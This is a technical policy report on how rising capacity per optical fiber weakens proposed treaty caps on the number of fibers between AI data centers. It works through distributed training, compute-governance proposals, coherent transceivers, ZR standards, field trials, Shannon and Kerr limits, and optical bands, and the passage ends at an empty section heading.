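# Rising capacity per optical fiber and the erosion of fiber-based caps on links between AI data centers

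## Fiber links between AI data centers and what a cap on them would limit

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as infrared light. Data centers send most of their heavy traffic to one another over such fibers, and companies that train large AI models now build or lease fiber routes so that distant data centers can work as one machine. A government that wanted to limit the size of that combined machine might therefore limit the connections. In this report, a link cap is any legal or treaty limit on the data connections between two AI data centers. The easiest kind to state is a fiber cap, which sets a maximum number of physical fibers between the two sites.

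The amount of data a fiber can carry depends on the equipment at its ends as well as on the glass, and that equipment keeps improving. A rule that allows twelve fibers therefore allows more traffic each time the operator installs better equipment. How much this matters depends on what the cap is for and on how a link works.

### Why limit the links at all

Proposed international agreements on AI rely largely on controlling computing power ("compute"), because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. If an agreement capped the compute at each site, a developer could build five sites just under the limit and train a single model across all of them. The cap would then restrain very little unless something prevented the sites from training a model together.

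Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which shows which way to adjust each parameter. The simplest way to spread this work over several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy before starting the next step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a hypothetical run of this kind over 23 American sites and 4,800 km of fiber, and concludes that it is technically feasible and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

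A narrow link slows joint training because the chips wait for one another. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of the company's Azure cloud business, explains that one slow part holds up the entire job while the other chips sit idle. A link cap would therefore lengthen the training steps without forbidding joint training, but if the link is narrow enough, splitting the run stops being worthwhile. That threshold depends on the size of the model and on how rarely the sites can synchronize without hurting the training.

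Companies already train AI models across multiple data centers. Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, so that they can train the same models. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* gives the distance between them as roughly 700 miles. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* lists other cases. Oracle and NVIDIA trained a language model across data centers about 1,000 km apart, and NVIDIA reported "more than 96% training scalability", meaning that the split slowed training only slightly. Google has said that it used multiple data centers to train Gemini.

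Companies link AI data centers mostly because they are short of electricity, not to hide from regulators. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that power and cooling are driving the largest clusters beyond single data centers. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the same reason, along with space, for the company's dedicated optical network. A cap on links would therefore restrict ordinary business, and a thick bundle of fiber between two sites is not in itself a sign of cheating.

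A link cap seems unnecessary for detecting training split across data centers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told the news outlet Transformer that fears about split training are overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model even across several locations, so a government could track their chip purchases and add up the sites. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish how they are being used. A link cap would still be useful under an agreement that lets large sites run existing models for customers (inference) but bars them from jointly training new ones, because copies of a model need to exchange gradients during training but little data when answering customers' questions.

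### What published proposals limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trace the idea of limiting connections between chips to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but cannot easily be networked with other chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes two versions, one capping the bandwidth between chips and the other capping how many chips may communicate during a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists among its open research questions how large such a group should be and how much outside bandwidth it should be allowed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a figure for the limit, 1 to 10 megabits per second between servers.

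The most treaty-like text is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put any chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips under monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if they work together over a network, or if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The 25 Gb/s figure therefore determines when two groups of chips count as one, and does not cap anyone's traffic. According to the accompanying notes, the threshold should be above the speed of ordinary internet connections, so that private individuals don't break the rules by accident, but low enough to make training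 across many small, unmonitored groups difficult.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds bandwidth or latency restrictions in five of them. None of its policy categories is a count of fibers, and no published proposal for counting the fibers between sites has turned up elsewhere. The fiber cap is therefore a design option rather than a law or treaty text.

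### One link from end to end

A link between two data centers starts at a network switch in the first one. A coherent transceiver, a small module that plugs into the switch, takes in electrical data and encodes it in the amplitude, phase and polarization of laser light. Each transceiver works at one wavelength, or color of light, which carries its own data stream. According to Nokia's *Scale-across networking*, AI and cloud companies are rapidly adopting modules that send 800 Gb/s each.

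A multiplexer then merges the light from many transceivers onto a single strand of fiber. Nokia sells terminals that combine 64 or more wavelengths and carry a total of 50 to 75 terabits per second (Tb/s; 1 Tb/s is 1,000 gigabits per second). A cheaper unit with 32 ports uses only the C band, the range of infrared light that long-distance systems usually use first, and carries 25 to 38.4 Tb/s.

Traffic in the other direction normally travels on a separate strand, which is why engineers count in fiber pairs. Light weakens in the glass, so long routes need an amplifier every 50 to 100 km. Each amplifier sits in a hut beside the route and boosts all the wavelengths on a strand at once, without converting them to electrical signals. The route from Wisconsin to Atlanta would need roughly 11 to 22 of these huts even if the cable ran in a straight line. At the far end, a second multiplexer working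 in reverse separates the wavelengths, and a transceiver for each one recovers the data. The multiplexers and amplifiers make up the line system.

Nokia says that cables in earlier builds commonly held 288 fiber pairs and that cables with up to 3,456 pairs are increasingly common. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber’s $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026) describes city routes with hundreds of strands per cable. A strand is lit when transceivers at both ends send light through it, and dark otherwise.

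A fiber's lit capacity is what its installed equipment can carry now, and its potential capacity is what it could carry with the best equipment on sale. An operator can raise lit capacity toward potential capacity while customers are using the line. IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T sets 1.6 Tbps long distance speed record* (2025) describes AT&T doing this on a 296 km route between Newark and Philadelphia. Without adding fiber, the company sent a new 1.6 Tb/s wavelength down a fiber that was already carrying live traffic at 100 and 400 Gb/s per wavelength.

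The gap between lit and potential capacity can be large. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of previously dark fiber, with a bandwidth of 136 Tb/s. Twelve strands make six pairs, so each pair carries just under 23 Tb/s each way, or half that if the company added both directions together. With terminals like Nokia's, the same six pairs could carry 300 to 450 Tb/s each way. The potential capacity is therefore at least twice the lit capacity, and perhaps more than six times, and a cap of 12 strands would permit all of it. Some of the strands may be spares, since StorageReview calls the fiber on this route redundant, and in that case the working strands carry more than the average above. The operator, WhiteFiber (2026), said in July that an earlier test on the route had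 reached 111.2 Tb/s using only a portion of the available spectrum.

### The capacity identity

The quantities in play fit into one line. For traffic in one direction,

$$C = N \times M \times B \times \eta$$

where $C$ is the capacity of the link in bits per second, $N$ is the number of fiber pairs, $M$ is the number of cores per strand (a core is a light path, and nearly all fiber in the ground has just one), $B$ is the usable spectrum per core in hertz, and $\eta$ is the spectral efficiency, the bits per second that the system carries in each hertz of spectrum.

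By Nokia's figures, the C band and the neighboring L band each span roughly 5 terahertz (THz), so a terminal that fills both and carries 50 to 75 Tb/s has a spectral efficiency of 5 to 7.5 bits per second per hertz. Multiplying the number of wavelengths by the data rate of each also gives the product of $B$ and $\eta$. Epoch AI assumed 64 wavelengths of 800 Gb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s per pair, and estimated that each 6,000 Tb/s link in its hypothetical network would need about 120 pairs.

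The factors are not fully independent. Every amplifier adds noise, so a longer route usually means a lower spectral efficiency. Efficiency can also differ from one band to another, so $\eta$ is an average. The identity is still exact, and a fiber cap fixes only $N$.

With the C band alone and an efficiency of 5 bits per second per hertz, the six pairs in the earlier example carry 150 Tb/s each way. Adding the L band doubles that to 300 Tb/s, and better transceivers that reach an efficiency of 7.5 raise it to 450 Tb/s. If the owner then replaced the cable with one that had four cores in every strand, the link would carry 1,800 Tb/s, twelve times the starting figure, and an inspector would still count twelve strands. This last change is the furthest off because it requires laying new fiber. Multi-core fiber is being standardized, but the manufacturers' group described in Cabling Installation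 & Maintenance's *Corning, AFL, Sumitomo, and TeraHop Form MSA to Standardize Multicore Fiber* is starting with short-reach connections. The drafters of a cap could close this gap in advance by counting cores instead of strands. No similar change to the count would limit spectrum or efficiency, because the operator can increase both by changing equipment without touching the cable.

A fiber cap is a coarse limit because the smallest allowance it can grant, short of banning the link, is one fiber pair. At 50 to 75 Tb/s, one pair can carry 2,000 to 3,000 times the 25 Gb/s at which MIRI's draft starts to treat two groups of chips as one. A fiber cap therefore can't replace that threshold, or the still lower limits that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. It could suit only an agreement that accepts large data centers with substantial links between them and tries to limit how tightly they combine.

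### Why count fibers anyway

People can check a fiber count by looking, whereas a limit in bits per second requires them to trust a meter. An inspector with access to the building can count the strands that end there without seeing any of the data on them. The count is a whole number and doesn't fluctuate with the time of day.

Fiber is also hard to add in secret. Epoch AI puts the cost of burying a cable at about $53,000 per kilometer and expects permits for construction across state lines to be complex. Transformer argues that a developer who scattered training over many small sites would still need a great deal of cable to join them, and that the construction would be easy to track. Long routes also have amplifier huts, which need power and upkeep and would have to be hidden too.

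This second argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the expense is in the digging. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and casing for 120 pairs cost around $6,700 per kilometer, or about $56 per pair, while installation costs $53,000 per kilometer. Anyone who digs a trench therefore has good reason to put in far more strands than they need today. Many routes already contain unused ("dark") strands, and Microsoft built its AI network partly from fiber it had acquired years earlier. New routes are slow to add, but using another pair on an existing route may require only equipment at the two ends and in the huts between them.

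Whoever drafts a fiber cap has to decide which strands count. If the cap covers every strand in the ground, a single 288-pair cable between two sites could breach it on the first day, even with nearly all of its strands dark. The treaty might then require owners to cut or seal the surplus. If the cap covers only lit strands, existing cables can stay as they are, but inspectors have to check the indoor panels where strands meet equipment, and a technician can connect another pair there much faster than a crew can dig. Either way, the count has to include indirect routes, or two sites could each run fiber to a third building and connect there. Counting only lit strands is probably more workable, but it gives up much of what made buried fiber attractive to a regulator.

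## Wavelengths from 100 gigabits to 1.6 terabits, and why fiber capacity rose less

A 1.6 Tb/s wavelength carries sixteen times as much data as the 100 Gb/s wavelengths that once filled long-distance fibers. Over the same generations of equipment, the capacity of a fiber using only the C band rose fourfold. Manufacturers advertise the rate of a wavelength, but a fiber cap erodes only as fast as the capacity of the whole fiber grows. Anyone estimating how long a cap would hold therefore needs to know why fiber capacity grew more slowly than wavelength rates.

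### From bits to light and back

A coherent transceiver first adds extra bits to the data so the receiver can find and correct errors. It then divides the stream into small groups of bits and encodes each group as a particular state of the light wave, called a symbol. The wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (how far through its cycle it is at a given moment) define the state. Engineers draw the possible states as points on a plane and call the pattern a constellation. QPSK, a constellation of four points, encodes two bits per symbol because two bits have four possible combinations. 16QAM has sixteen points and encodes four bits per symbol.

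Digital-to-analog converters turn the symbols into voltages, which drive a modulator that alters a laser beam. The transceiver does this simultaneously for two polarizations, light waves that vibrate at right angles to each other. They can share one fiber and one color because the receiver can separate them.

A light detector alone registers only brightness, so it would lose the phase. The receiving transceiver therefore mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, tuned to almost the same frequency, and recovers both amplitude and phase from the interference. A processor then reverses the distortions that the signal picked up on the way. For example, different frequencies travel through glass at slightly different speeds, which smears the symbols into one another. Finally, the processor works out which constellation point each symbol was meant to be and uses the extra bits to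 correct its mistakes.

The data rate of a wavelength follows from these steps:

$$R = S \times b \times 2 \times r$$

Here $S$ is the symbol rate in gigabaud (GBd), or billions of symbols per second, $b$ is the number of bits per symbol in each polarization, 2 is the number of polarizations, and $r$ is the share of bits left for data after error correction and other overhead. A data sheet for Nokia's 400 Gb/s modules lists 16QAM at 59.844 GBd. Multiplying that rate by 16QAM's 4 bits per symbol and by 2 polarizations gives 479 Gb/s, of which 400 Gb/s is data and the other 16% is overhead.

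An engineer who wants a faster wavelength can raise $b$ or $S$. Raising $b$ adds points to the constellation. At the same power, the points then sit closer together, so less noise is enough to turn one into another. Raising $S$ avoids that problem but uses more spectrum. A steady laser beam has almost a single frequency, but any change in the beam spreads its light over neighboring frequencies, and faster changes spread it more widely. A 200 GBd signal fills about 200 GHz even with ideally shaped pulses, and real equipment usually needs some extra margin.

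The C band provides about 4,800 GHz of spectrum. Juniper's specification for a 400 Gb/s module, for instance, lists channels from 191.3 to 196.1 THz. If engineers double the symbol rate and change nothing else, each wavelength carries twice as much data, but only half as many wavelengths fit, so the fiber's total capacity doesn't change.

### Sixteen times the rate, four times the capacity

Helen Xenos, a marketing director at the optical equipment maker Ciena, said in Gazettabyte's *OIF adds a short-reach design to its 1600ZR/ ZR+ portfolio* that not long ago, 96 wavelengths of 100 Gb/s or 64 wavelengths of 400 Gb/s filled the C band. Ciena's newest equipment fills it with 24. Dividing the band's width by the number of wavelengths gives the width of each channel, and dividing the data rate of each wavelength by that width gives the spectral efficiency.

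| Rate per wavelength | Channel width | Wavelengths in the C band | Capacity per fiber, one way | Spectral efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 50 GHz | 96 | 9.6 Tb/s | 2 bit/s/Hz |
| 400 Gb/s | 75 GHz | 64 | 25.6 Tb/s | 5.3 bit/s/Hz |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 200 GHz | 24 | 38.4 Tb/s | 8 bit/s/Hz |

From the top row to the bottom, each channel became four times as wide and four times as efficient, so the rate per wavelength rose sixteenfold. Only the gain in efficiency added capacity to the fiber, because fewer channels fit in the same spectrum when each is wider. An inspector who counted wavelengths would have seen the number on each fiber fall from 96 to 24, while the limit on C-band traffic under a cap of twelve strands, or six pairs, rose from 57.6 to 230.4 Tb/s each way.

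Most of the gain in fiber capacity came with the step from 100 to 400 Gb/s, which multiplied capacity by 2.7. The step from 400 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s multiplied it by only 1.5, though both steps quadrupled the rate of a wavelength. Cisco's *Coherent Optics* (2023), a set of slides on successive generations of transceivers, shows the same pattern. For the generation at 30 to 34 GBd, the slides list rapid improvements in fiber capacity, which came with the move from QPSK to 16QAM. For the generation at 120 to 136 GBd, they list a spectral efficiency improvement of about 20%.

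Part of the early gain came from leaving less unused spectrum between wavelengths, and that gain can't be repeated. A signal of 30 to 34 GBd fills only about two thirds of a 50 GHz channel. The chip in Ciena's 1.6 Tb/s equipment, the WaveLogic 6 Extreme, runs at up to 200 GBd in a 200 GHz channel, which leaves almost no gap between wavelengths. To reach 1.6 Tb/s at that symbol rate, each symbol must carry eight bits of data across the two polarizations, plus overhead, so the constellation needs more than the sixteen points of 16QAM.

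The 38.4 Tb/s in the table is the rate of one channel multiplied by the number of channels that fit on a fiber. That is the right figure for calculating what a cap permits, but a fiber on a long or old route may carry less.

### Standard modules and the 25.6 terabit plateau

Many links between data centers use simpler equipment than Ciena's. Since 2020 much of the industry has built pluggable modules to common specifications, so a buyer can plug one company's module into another company's switch. The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an industry body with more than 150 members, publishes the specifications. Karl Gass, a vice chair of the OIF group that writes them, says in *Coherent Optics in the Datacenter* (2024) that the development of 40 Gb/s equipment had been highly fragmented, and that the OIF's work on 100 Gb/s then united the industry around one framework, including a single type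 of modulation.

The ZR family matters most here. OIF published the 400ZR agreement, for 400 Gb/s over one wavelength, in April 2020, the 800ZR agreement in 2024 and the 1600ZR agreement in September 2026. ZR modules cover a single stretch of fiber up to about 120 km long, with no amplifier huts along the way. The related ZR+ modules cover chains of amplified stretches, up to about 1,000 km. WhiteFiber's 83 km route would be within ZR range, while the roughly 1,100 km between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta is slightly beyond the nominal range of ZR+.

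All three ZR generations use 16QAM, so the number of bits per symbol stayed fixed. Each doubling of the data rate required doubling the symbol rate, and the channels widened to match.

| Standard | Symbol rate | Channel width | Wavelengths in the C band | Capacity per fiber, one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400ZR | 60 GBd | 75 GHz | 64 | 25.6 Tb/s |
| 800ZR | about 120 GBd | 150 GHz | 32 | 25.6 Tb/s |
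| 1600ZR | about 235 GBd | 300 GHz (planned) | 16 | 25.6 Tb/s |

One 1600ZR wavelength takes up 300 GHz and carries 1.6 Tb/s, the same as four adjacent 400ZR wavelengths. Replacing every 400ZR module on a full fiber with 1600ZR modules therefore adds no capacity.

The 300 GHz in the last row comes from planning documents and remains unconfirmed. The documents are the Cisco slides of 2023 and slides by Ciena that Optica (2024), a scientific society for optics, published after a webinar. The Ciena slides give 300 GHz for both 1600ZR and 1600ZR+. Semiconductor Today's *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA* (2026) confirms the rate and reach in the final agreement (1.6 Tb/s on one wavelength, up to 120 km) but gives no channel width. The planned figure can't be far off, though, because Gazettabyte reports that the working group settled on about 235 GBd, and a signal at that rate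 needs at least 235 GHz. At most 20 such signals fit in the C band, for a total of 32 Tb/s. Even then, the standard modules would have raised the capacity of a fiber by a quarter while the rate per wavelength quadrupled.

Channel width can also change while the rate of each wavelength stays the same. OIF revised the 400ZR agreement to add support for 75 GHz channels, and Juniper's module accepts either 75 or 100 GHz. The C band holds 48 wavelengths (19.2 Tb/s) with 100 GHz channels and 64 wavelengths (25.6 Tb/s) with 75 GHz channels. A fiber can therefore carry a third more traffic with the same type of transceiver, if the multiplexers allow the closer spacing and the operator adds modules to fill the new slots.

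Data center companies want faster standard modules, even though they add so little capacity per fiber, mostly because one fast module is cheaper to buy, power and house than four slow ones. Cisco's slides give power and cost as the reasons for putting 1.6 Tb/s on a single wavelength, and Semiconductor Today's account of the agreement stresses power, cost and floor space. These are good reasons for a company that can use another pair of fibers whenever it needs one.

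A company under a fiber cap can't do that, so it would choose differently. Xenos told Gazettabyte that the best "embedded" transceivers, which are larger and sit in their own chassis, are 1.3 to 2 times as spectrally efficient as pluggables of the same rate, which matters where fiber is scarce. Ciena sells both kinds, so it has no obvious reason to understate the performance of pluggables, and the tables above give a ratio of 1.5 (38.4 against 25.6 Tb/s). Because a cap makes fiber scarce by law, operators who now use pluggables for convenience would have a reason to switch to embedded transceivers. A regulator who had estimated the traffic on a capped link from the modules in use before the rule would then have set the cap too high.

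The equipment takes little space. Ciena's chassis holds eight wavelengths in two units of rack height, about 9 cm, so three chassis at each end fill the C band of a fiber pair.

### How far 1.6 terabits reaches

The highest rates used to work only over short distances. When Ciena announced its previous chip in 2019, the top rate of 800 Gb/s reached about 200 km. Operators have since sent 1.6 Tb/s much further over installed fiber.

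| Operator | Distance | Rate of the wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| A European operator, with Huawei | 96.5 km | 1.66 Tb/s |
| AT&T | 296 km | 1.6 Tb/s |
| Arelion | 470 km | 1.6 Tb/s |
| Telstra | 736 km | 1.6 Tb/s |
| China Mobile | 960 km | 1.6 Tb/s |
| Lumen | 3,050 km | 1.2 Tb/s |

Arelion's trial ran on its live network in Virginia, between a data center in Ashburn and an undersea cable landing station. AT&T's wavelength carried two complete 800 Gb/s Ethernet circuits, according to IEEE ComSoc. Together, the trials indicate that 1.6 Tb/s wavelengths could connect most pairs of data centers that a company would want to join for training.

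Fiber capacity has risen less than the data rate per wavelength. Telstra's trial doubled the rate per wavelength but raised the system's capacity by only 14.3%. If the system used the same amount of spectrum before and after, the new channels must have been 1.75 times as wide as the old ones, since 2 divided by 1.75 is 1.143.

China Mobile's trial, described in Caijing's *重大突破，国产1.6T光传输创新纪录！热门赛道再迎催化* (2026), shows how the extra distance can reduce a fiber's total capacity. The company and its partners spent two years raising the symbol rate from 130 to 230 GBd, then sent 1.6 Tb/s over 960 km of the most common kind of fiber. A higher symbol rate lets each symbol carry fewer bits, which makes the signal more robust. But at 230 GBd a wavelength needs at least 230 GHz, so at most 20 would fit in the C band. Together they would carry at most 32 Tb/s, compared with 38.4 Tb/s for the 200 GHz channels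 on Arelion's shorter route.

Shorter links allow higher spectral efficiency. Huawei (2021) reported a trial over 96.5 km of installed fiber with 34 wavelengths, each carrying 1.66 Tb/s in a 150 GHz channel, for a total of more than 56 Tb/s at over 11 bit/s/Hz. That efficiency is higher than any in the first table, and it came three years before Ciena's 1.6 Tb/s equipment went on sale. The trial is also better evidence of capacity than most of the others because it used a full set of wavelengths. For two data centers less than 100 km apart, 38.4 Tb/s therefore underestimates what the C band can eventually carry.

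### What is on sale, and the first 3.2 terabit experiments

Embedded 1.6 Tb/s transceivers have been available since about September 2024, when Ciena released its chip after a delay of several months. Pluggable ones are arriving two years later. Marvell, a chip company, said it expected to send customers the first samples of its 1.6 Tb/s module in the second half of 2026, and samples normally come well before large deliveries. Gazettabyte reports that the OIF's members had hoped each 1600ZR module would use 26 watts but came to expect 30 or more, which means more heat.

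Most of the installed base is slower. *Optics In and Around the Data Center* (Gareau, 2026), a presentation to an International Telecommunication Union workshop, reports that 400 Gb/s pluggables are shipping by the hundreds of thousands a year and 800 Gb/s ones are only starting to ship in volume. New modules will also often run below their top speed at first. Gass's slides include an upgrade path in which an operator installs a 1.6 Tb/s module and runs it in 400ZR mode until the equipment at the other end supports the higher speed.

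Headlines about 3.2 Tb/s can refer to quite different things. *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission* (St-Arnault, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 Tb/s over 2 km, but that is the sum of eight lanes of 400 Gb/s each. The lanes used direct detection, in which the receiver measures only the brightness of the light (here, four levels of it). Links of this type suit the inside of a data center campus, and the experiment doesn't show how much a long-distance wavelength can carry.

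The closest coherent result is in *Frequency-switching Coherent Reception for Hardware-efficient High-baud-rate Optical Transmission Experiments* (Yamazaki, Shibahara and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.94 Tb/s on a single wavelength at 288 GBd with the transmitter connected directly to the receiver, and 2.88 Tb/s after 80 km of standard fiber. Even the best laboratory receivers are too slow to capture the whole signal at that speed. The researchers therefore took a short burst, made a delayed copy, recorded the lower half of the spectrum from the original and the upper half from the copy, and joined the halves in software. The method works only on recorded bursts, so it can show that the signal is sound but can't serve as a working link.

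For a fiber cap, the more relevant figure from this experiment is the number of bits per symbol. Dividing 2.88 Tb/s by 288 GBd gives 10 bits, so the spectral efficiency can't be much above 10 bit/s/Hz, however tightly the channels are packed. Huawei's trial had already exceeded 10 bit/s/Hz in 2021 on a slightly longer fiber, with a little over half the data rate per wavelength. If the industry reached 3.2 Tb/s as it reached 1600ZR, by keeping 16QAM and doubling the symbol rate again, each wavelength would need 600 GHz, and the eight that fit would again carry 25.6 Tb/s in total.

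### The Shannon limit

Spectral efficiency has a ceiling, which Claude Shannon worked out in 1948. Noise blurs every constellation point into a small cloud. Error correction can cope with some overlap between clouds, but for a given level of noise there is a rate above which no code, however clever, can deliver the data reliably. For a signal in two polarizations, that rate is

$$C = 2B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

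where $B$ is the spectrum in hertz and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise in the same spectrum. Dividing both sides by $B$ gives the highest possible spectral efficiency:

$$\eta_{\max} = 2\log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

Capacity rises in proportion to spectrum but only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Reaching 8 bit/s/Hz, the efficiency of the 1.6 Tb/s row, requires $\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ to be at least 4, which means an SNR of at least $2^4 - 1 = 15$. Reaching 16 bit/s/Hz requires an SNR of at least $2^8 - 1 = 255$, so doubling capacity without adding spectrum raises the minimum SNR 17-fold.

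The same formula explains why the early gains were large and the later ones small. The 100 Gb/s generation, at 2 bit/s/Hz, needs an SNR of at least 1, which means the signal must be at least as strong as the noise. The minimum rises to a little over 5 at 5.3 bit/s/Hz and to about 44 at the 11 bit/s/Hz of Huawei's trial. Real equipment needs more than the minimum because practical codes fall somewhat short of Shannon's limit and operators leave a margin for aging equipment and cable repairs.

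The gap between practice and the limit has been closing, partly through probabilistic constellation shaping. A shaped signal uses the low-power points near the center of the constellation more often than the high-power points at the edge. This lowers the average power, so the transmitter can space all the points further apart and still use the same power as an unshaped signal. Marvell reports that shaping extended the reach of its 800 Gb/s module from 500 to 1,000 km, and says the technique brings fiber close to the Shannon limit. As equipment approaches the limit, better coding can add less, and further progress depends on raising the SNR.

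### Why more power stops helping

Sending more light into the fiber makes the signal stronger. Up to a point, doubling the launch power (the power of each wavelength as it enters the fiber) doubles the SNR, because the amplifiers along a route add the same amount of noise whatever the signal's strength.

But the refractive index of glass, which determines how fast light moves through it, rises very slightly with the light's intensity. This is the Kerr effect. The data on every wavelength makes the intensity inside a fiber vary billions of times a second, so each wavelength's own signal and its neighbors cause small, erratic shifts in its phase. These shifts are negligible over a meter of glass but add up over a hundred kilometers.

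Engineers usually estimate the damage with the Gaussian noise model, or GN model, which treats the distortion as one more source of random noise. In this model the power of the distortion grows with the cube of the launch power:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{P}{A + kP^3}$$

$P$ is the launch power per wavelength, $A$ is the noise from the amplifiers, and $k$ depends on the fiber and on how densely the wavelengths fill it. At low power $A$ dominates the denominator and the SNR rises along with $P$. At high power $kP^3$ dominates and the SNR falls as $1/P^2$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

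$$P_{\mathrm{opt}} = \left(\frac{A}{2k}\right)^{1/3}$$

where the distortion is exactly half as strong as the amplifier noise. An operator who doubles the power from there makes the distortion eight times as strong and loses 40% of the SNR. Halving the power loses about 30%. Stronger lasers and amplifiers therefore don't raise the ceiling once a system runs at its best power.

The limit falls with distance because each amplified stretch of fiber adds roughly the same amounts of amplifier noise and distortion, so $A$ and $k$ both grow in proportion to the number of stretches. The best power stays the same, because it depends on the ratio of the two, and the best SNR is inversely proportional to the length of the route. If a 1,000 km route has an SNR of 15, its limit is 8 bit/s/Hz. The same kind of fiber and amplifiers would allow 9.9 bit/s/Hz over 500 km and 6.2 over 2,000 km. Each doubling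 of the distance lowers the limit by almost 2 bit/s/Hz, and by somewhat less once the SNR is low. The trials roughly fit this pattern, with over 11 bit/s/Hz at 96.5 km, 8 at 470 km, and a lower rate per wavelength at 3,050 km.

On short routes, the equipment may limit capacity more than the fiber does. Yamazaki and colleagues measured an SNR of 17.3 decibels, or about 54, with no fiber between transmitter and receiver, so all of that noise came from the equipment. By Shannon's formula, an SNR of 54 at 288 GBd allows at most 3.3 Tb/s, and the experiment reached 2.94. Eighty kilometers of fiber reduced the SNR only to about 47. Over such distances, cleaner electronics could still raise efficiency, but on a 1,000 km route, amplifier noise and the Kerr effect would cancel most of the improvement. Better transceivers would therefore weaken a fiber cap more between neighboring sites than between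 distant ones.

### What correcting the distortion could still gain

The Kerr distortion, which the GN model treats as noise, follows from the data in the fiber by known physics, so a processor that knew all the signals could calculate most of it and subtract it. Ciena's chip already does some of this. Gazettabyte reports that better handling of these distortions improves the chip's signal by 0.25 to 1 decibel. At an SNR of 15, that gives 2% to 8% more capacity by Shannon's formula.

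The model also gives an estimate of the gain from better correction. At the best launch power, the SNR varies with the inverse cube root of $k$. A processor that removed half of the distortion would raise the SNR by a factor of 1.26, or 1 decibel, which is the top of Ciena's range. Removing seven eighths of the distortion would double the SNR and raise the limit by 24%, from 8 to 9.9 bit/s/Hz. On the C band, this would raise the limit from 38.4 to about 48 Tb/s.

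Removing that much would be very hard on an ordinary network. A large part of the distortion on any wavelength comes from the other wavelengths, and a receiver normally decodes only its own. The calculation would also add an enormous load to a chip that already performs 1,600 trillion operations per second. And amplifier noise mixes with the signals along the way, so even a perfect calculation would leave some distortion.

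Distortion might be easier to correct on links between AI data centers. Gareau describes these links as dedicated systems that use the whole fiber for one kind of traffic, and sets out a "full spectrum modem" designed to work across many channels at once. A company that owns every wavelength on the fiber could at least try to correct distortion across them jointly, but this would still fall far short of doubling capacity. In the GN model, reaching 16 bit/s/Hz requires a seventeenfold improvement in SNR, which would mean cutting the distortion to about a five-thousandth of its level or shortening the route to a seventeenth of its length. A company that needs twice the traffic from a fixed number of fibers will find it far easier to add spectrum, starting with the L band.

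## Using more of the spectrum: the C band, the L band and beyond

Jarmolovičius, Buglia and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Ultrawideband optical fibre throughput in the presence of total optical power constraints* that the range of infrared light that ordinary glass fiber carries with low loss is about 59 THz wide. A system that uses only the C band fills about a twelfth of that range. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the spectrum used, so the unused part is the largest source of additional capacity in a fiber that is already in the ground, and a fiber cap doesn't restrict its use.

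### Why long-distance systems began in the C band

Light fades least in glass at wavelengths of roughly 1,550 to 1,580 nanometers (nm). Microscopic irregularities in the glass scatter shorter wavelengths more strongly, and the glass absorbs more of the longer ones. In *Ultra-Wideband Transmission Systems From an Energy Perspective*, Sohanpal, Jarmolovičius and colleagues (2026) used data from an installed fiber that loses 0.2 decibels per kilometer even near the best wavelengths, so one fortieth of the light remains after 80 km.

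The amplifiers along a route make up for this loss, and erbium happens to amplify light in this same region. An erbium amplifier contains a length of fiber with a small amount of erbium in the glass. A pump laser raises the erbium ions to a higher energy, and a passing signal photon then triggers an ion to release a second, identical photon. This works across the whole C band.

Other bands need different amplifiers. Sohanpal and colleagues, most of them at University College London (UCL), measured a good present-day amplifier for each of five bands. In the table, the noise figure is how much an amplifier lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, and efficiency is the share of electrical power it converts into signal light.

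| Band | Wavelengths | Width | Usual amplifier | Noise figure | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1,260–1,360 nm | 17.5 THz | Bismuth | 5 dB | 0.4–0.7% |
| E | 1,360–1,460 nm | 15.1 THz | Bismuth | 6.5 dB | 1.2–1.3% |
| S | 1,460–1,530 nm | 9.4 THz | Thulium | 7 dB | 1.2% |
| C | 1,530–1,565 nm | 4.4 THz | Erbium | 5 dB | 5% |
| L | 1,565–1,625 nm | 7.1 THz | Erbium | 6 dB | 3.7% |
| U | 1,625–1,675 nm | 5.5 THz | Raman | – | – |

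Commercial C-band systems run slightly past both edges of the band and use about 4.8 THz. Commercial L-band systems usually use about the same width, which is well short of the full L band.

### What the L band needs along the route

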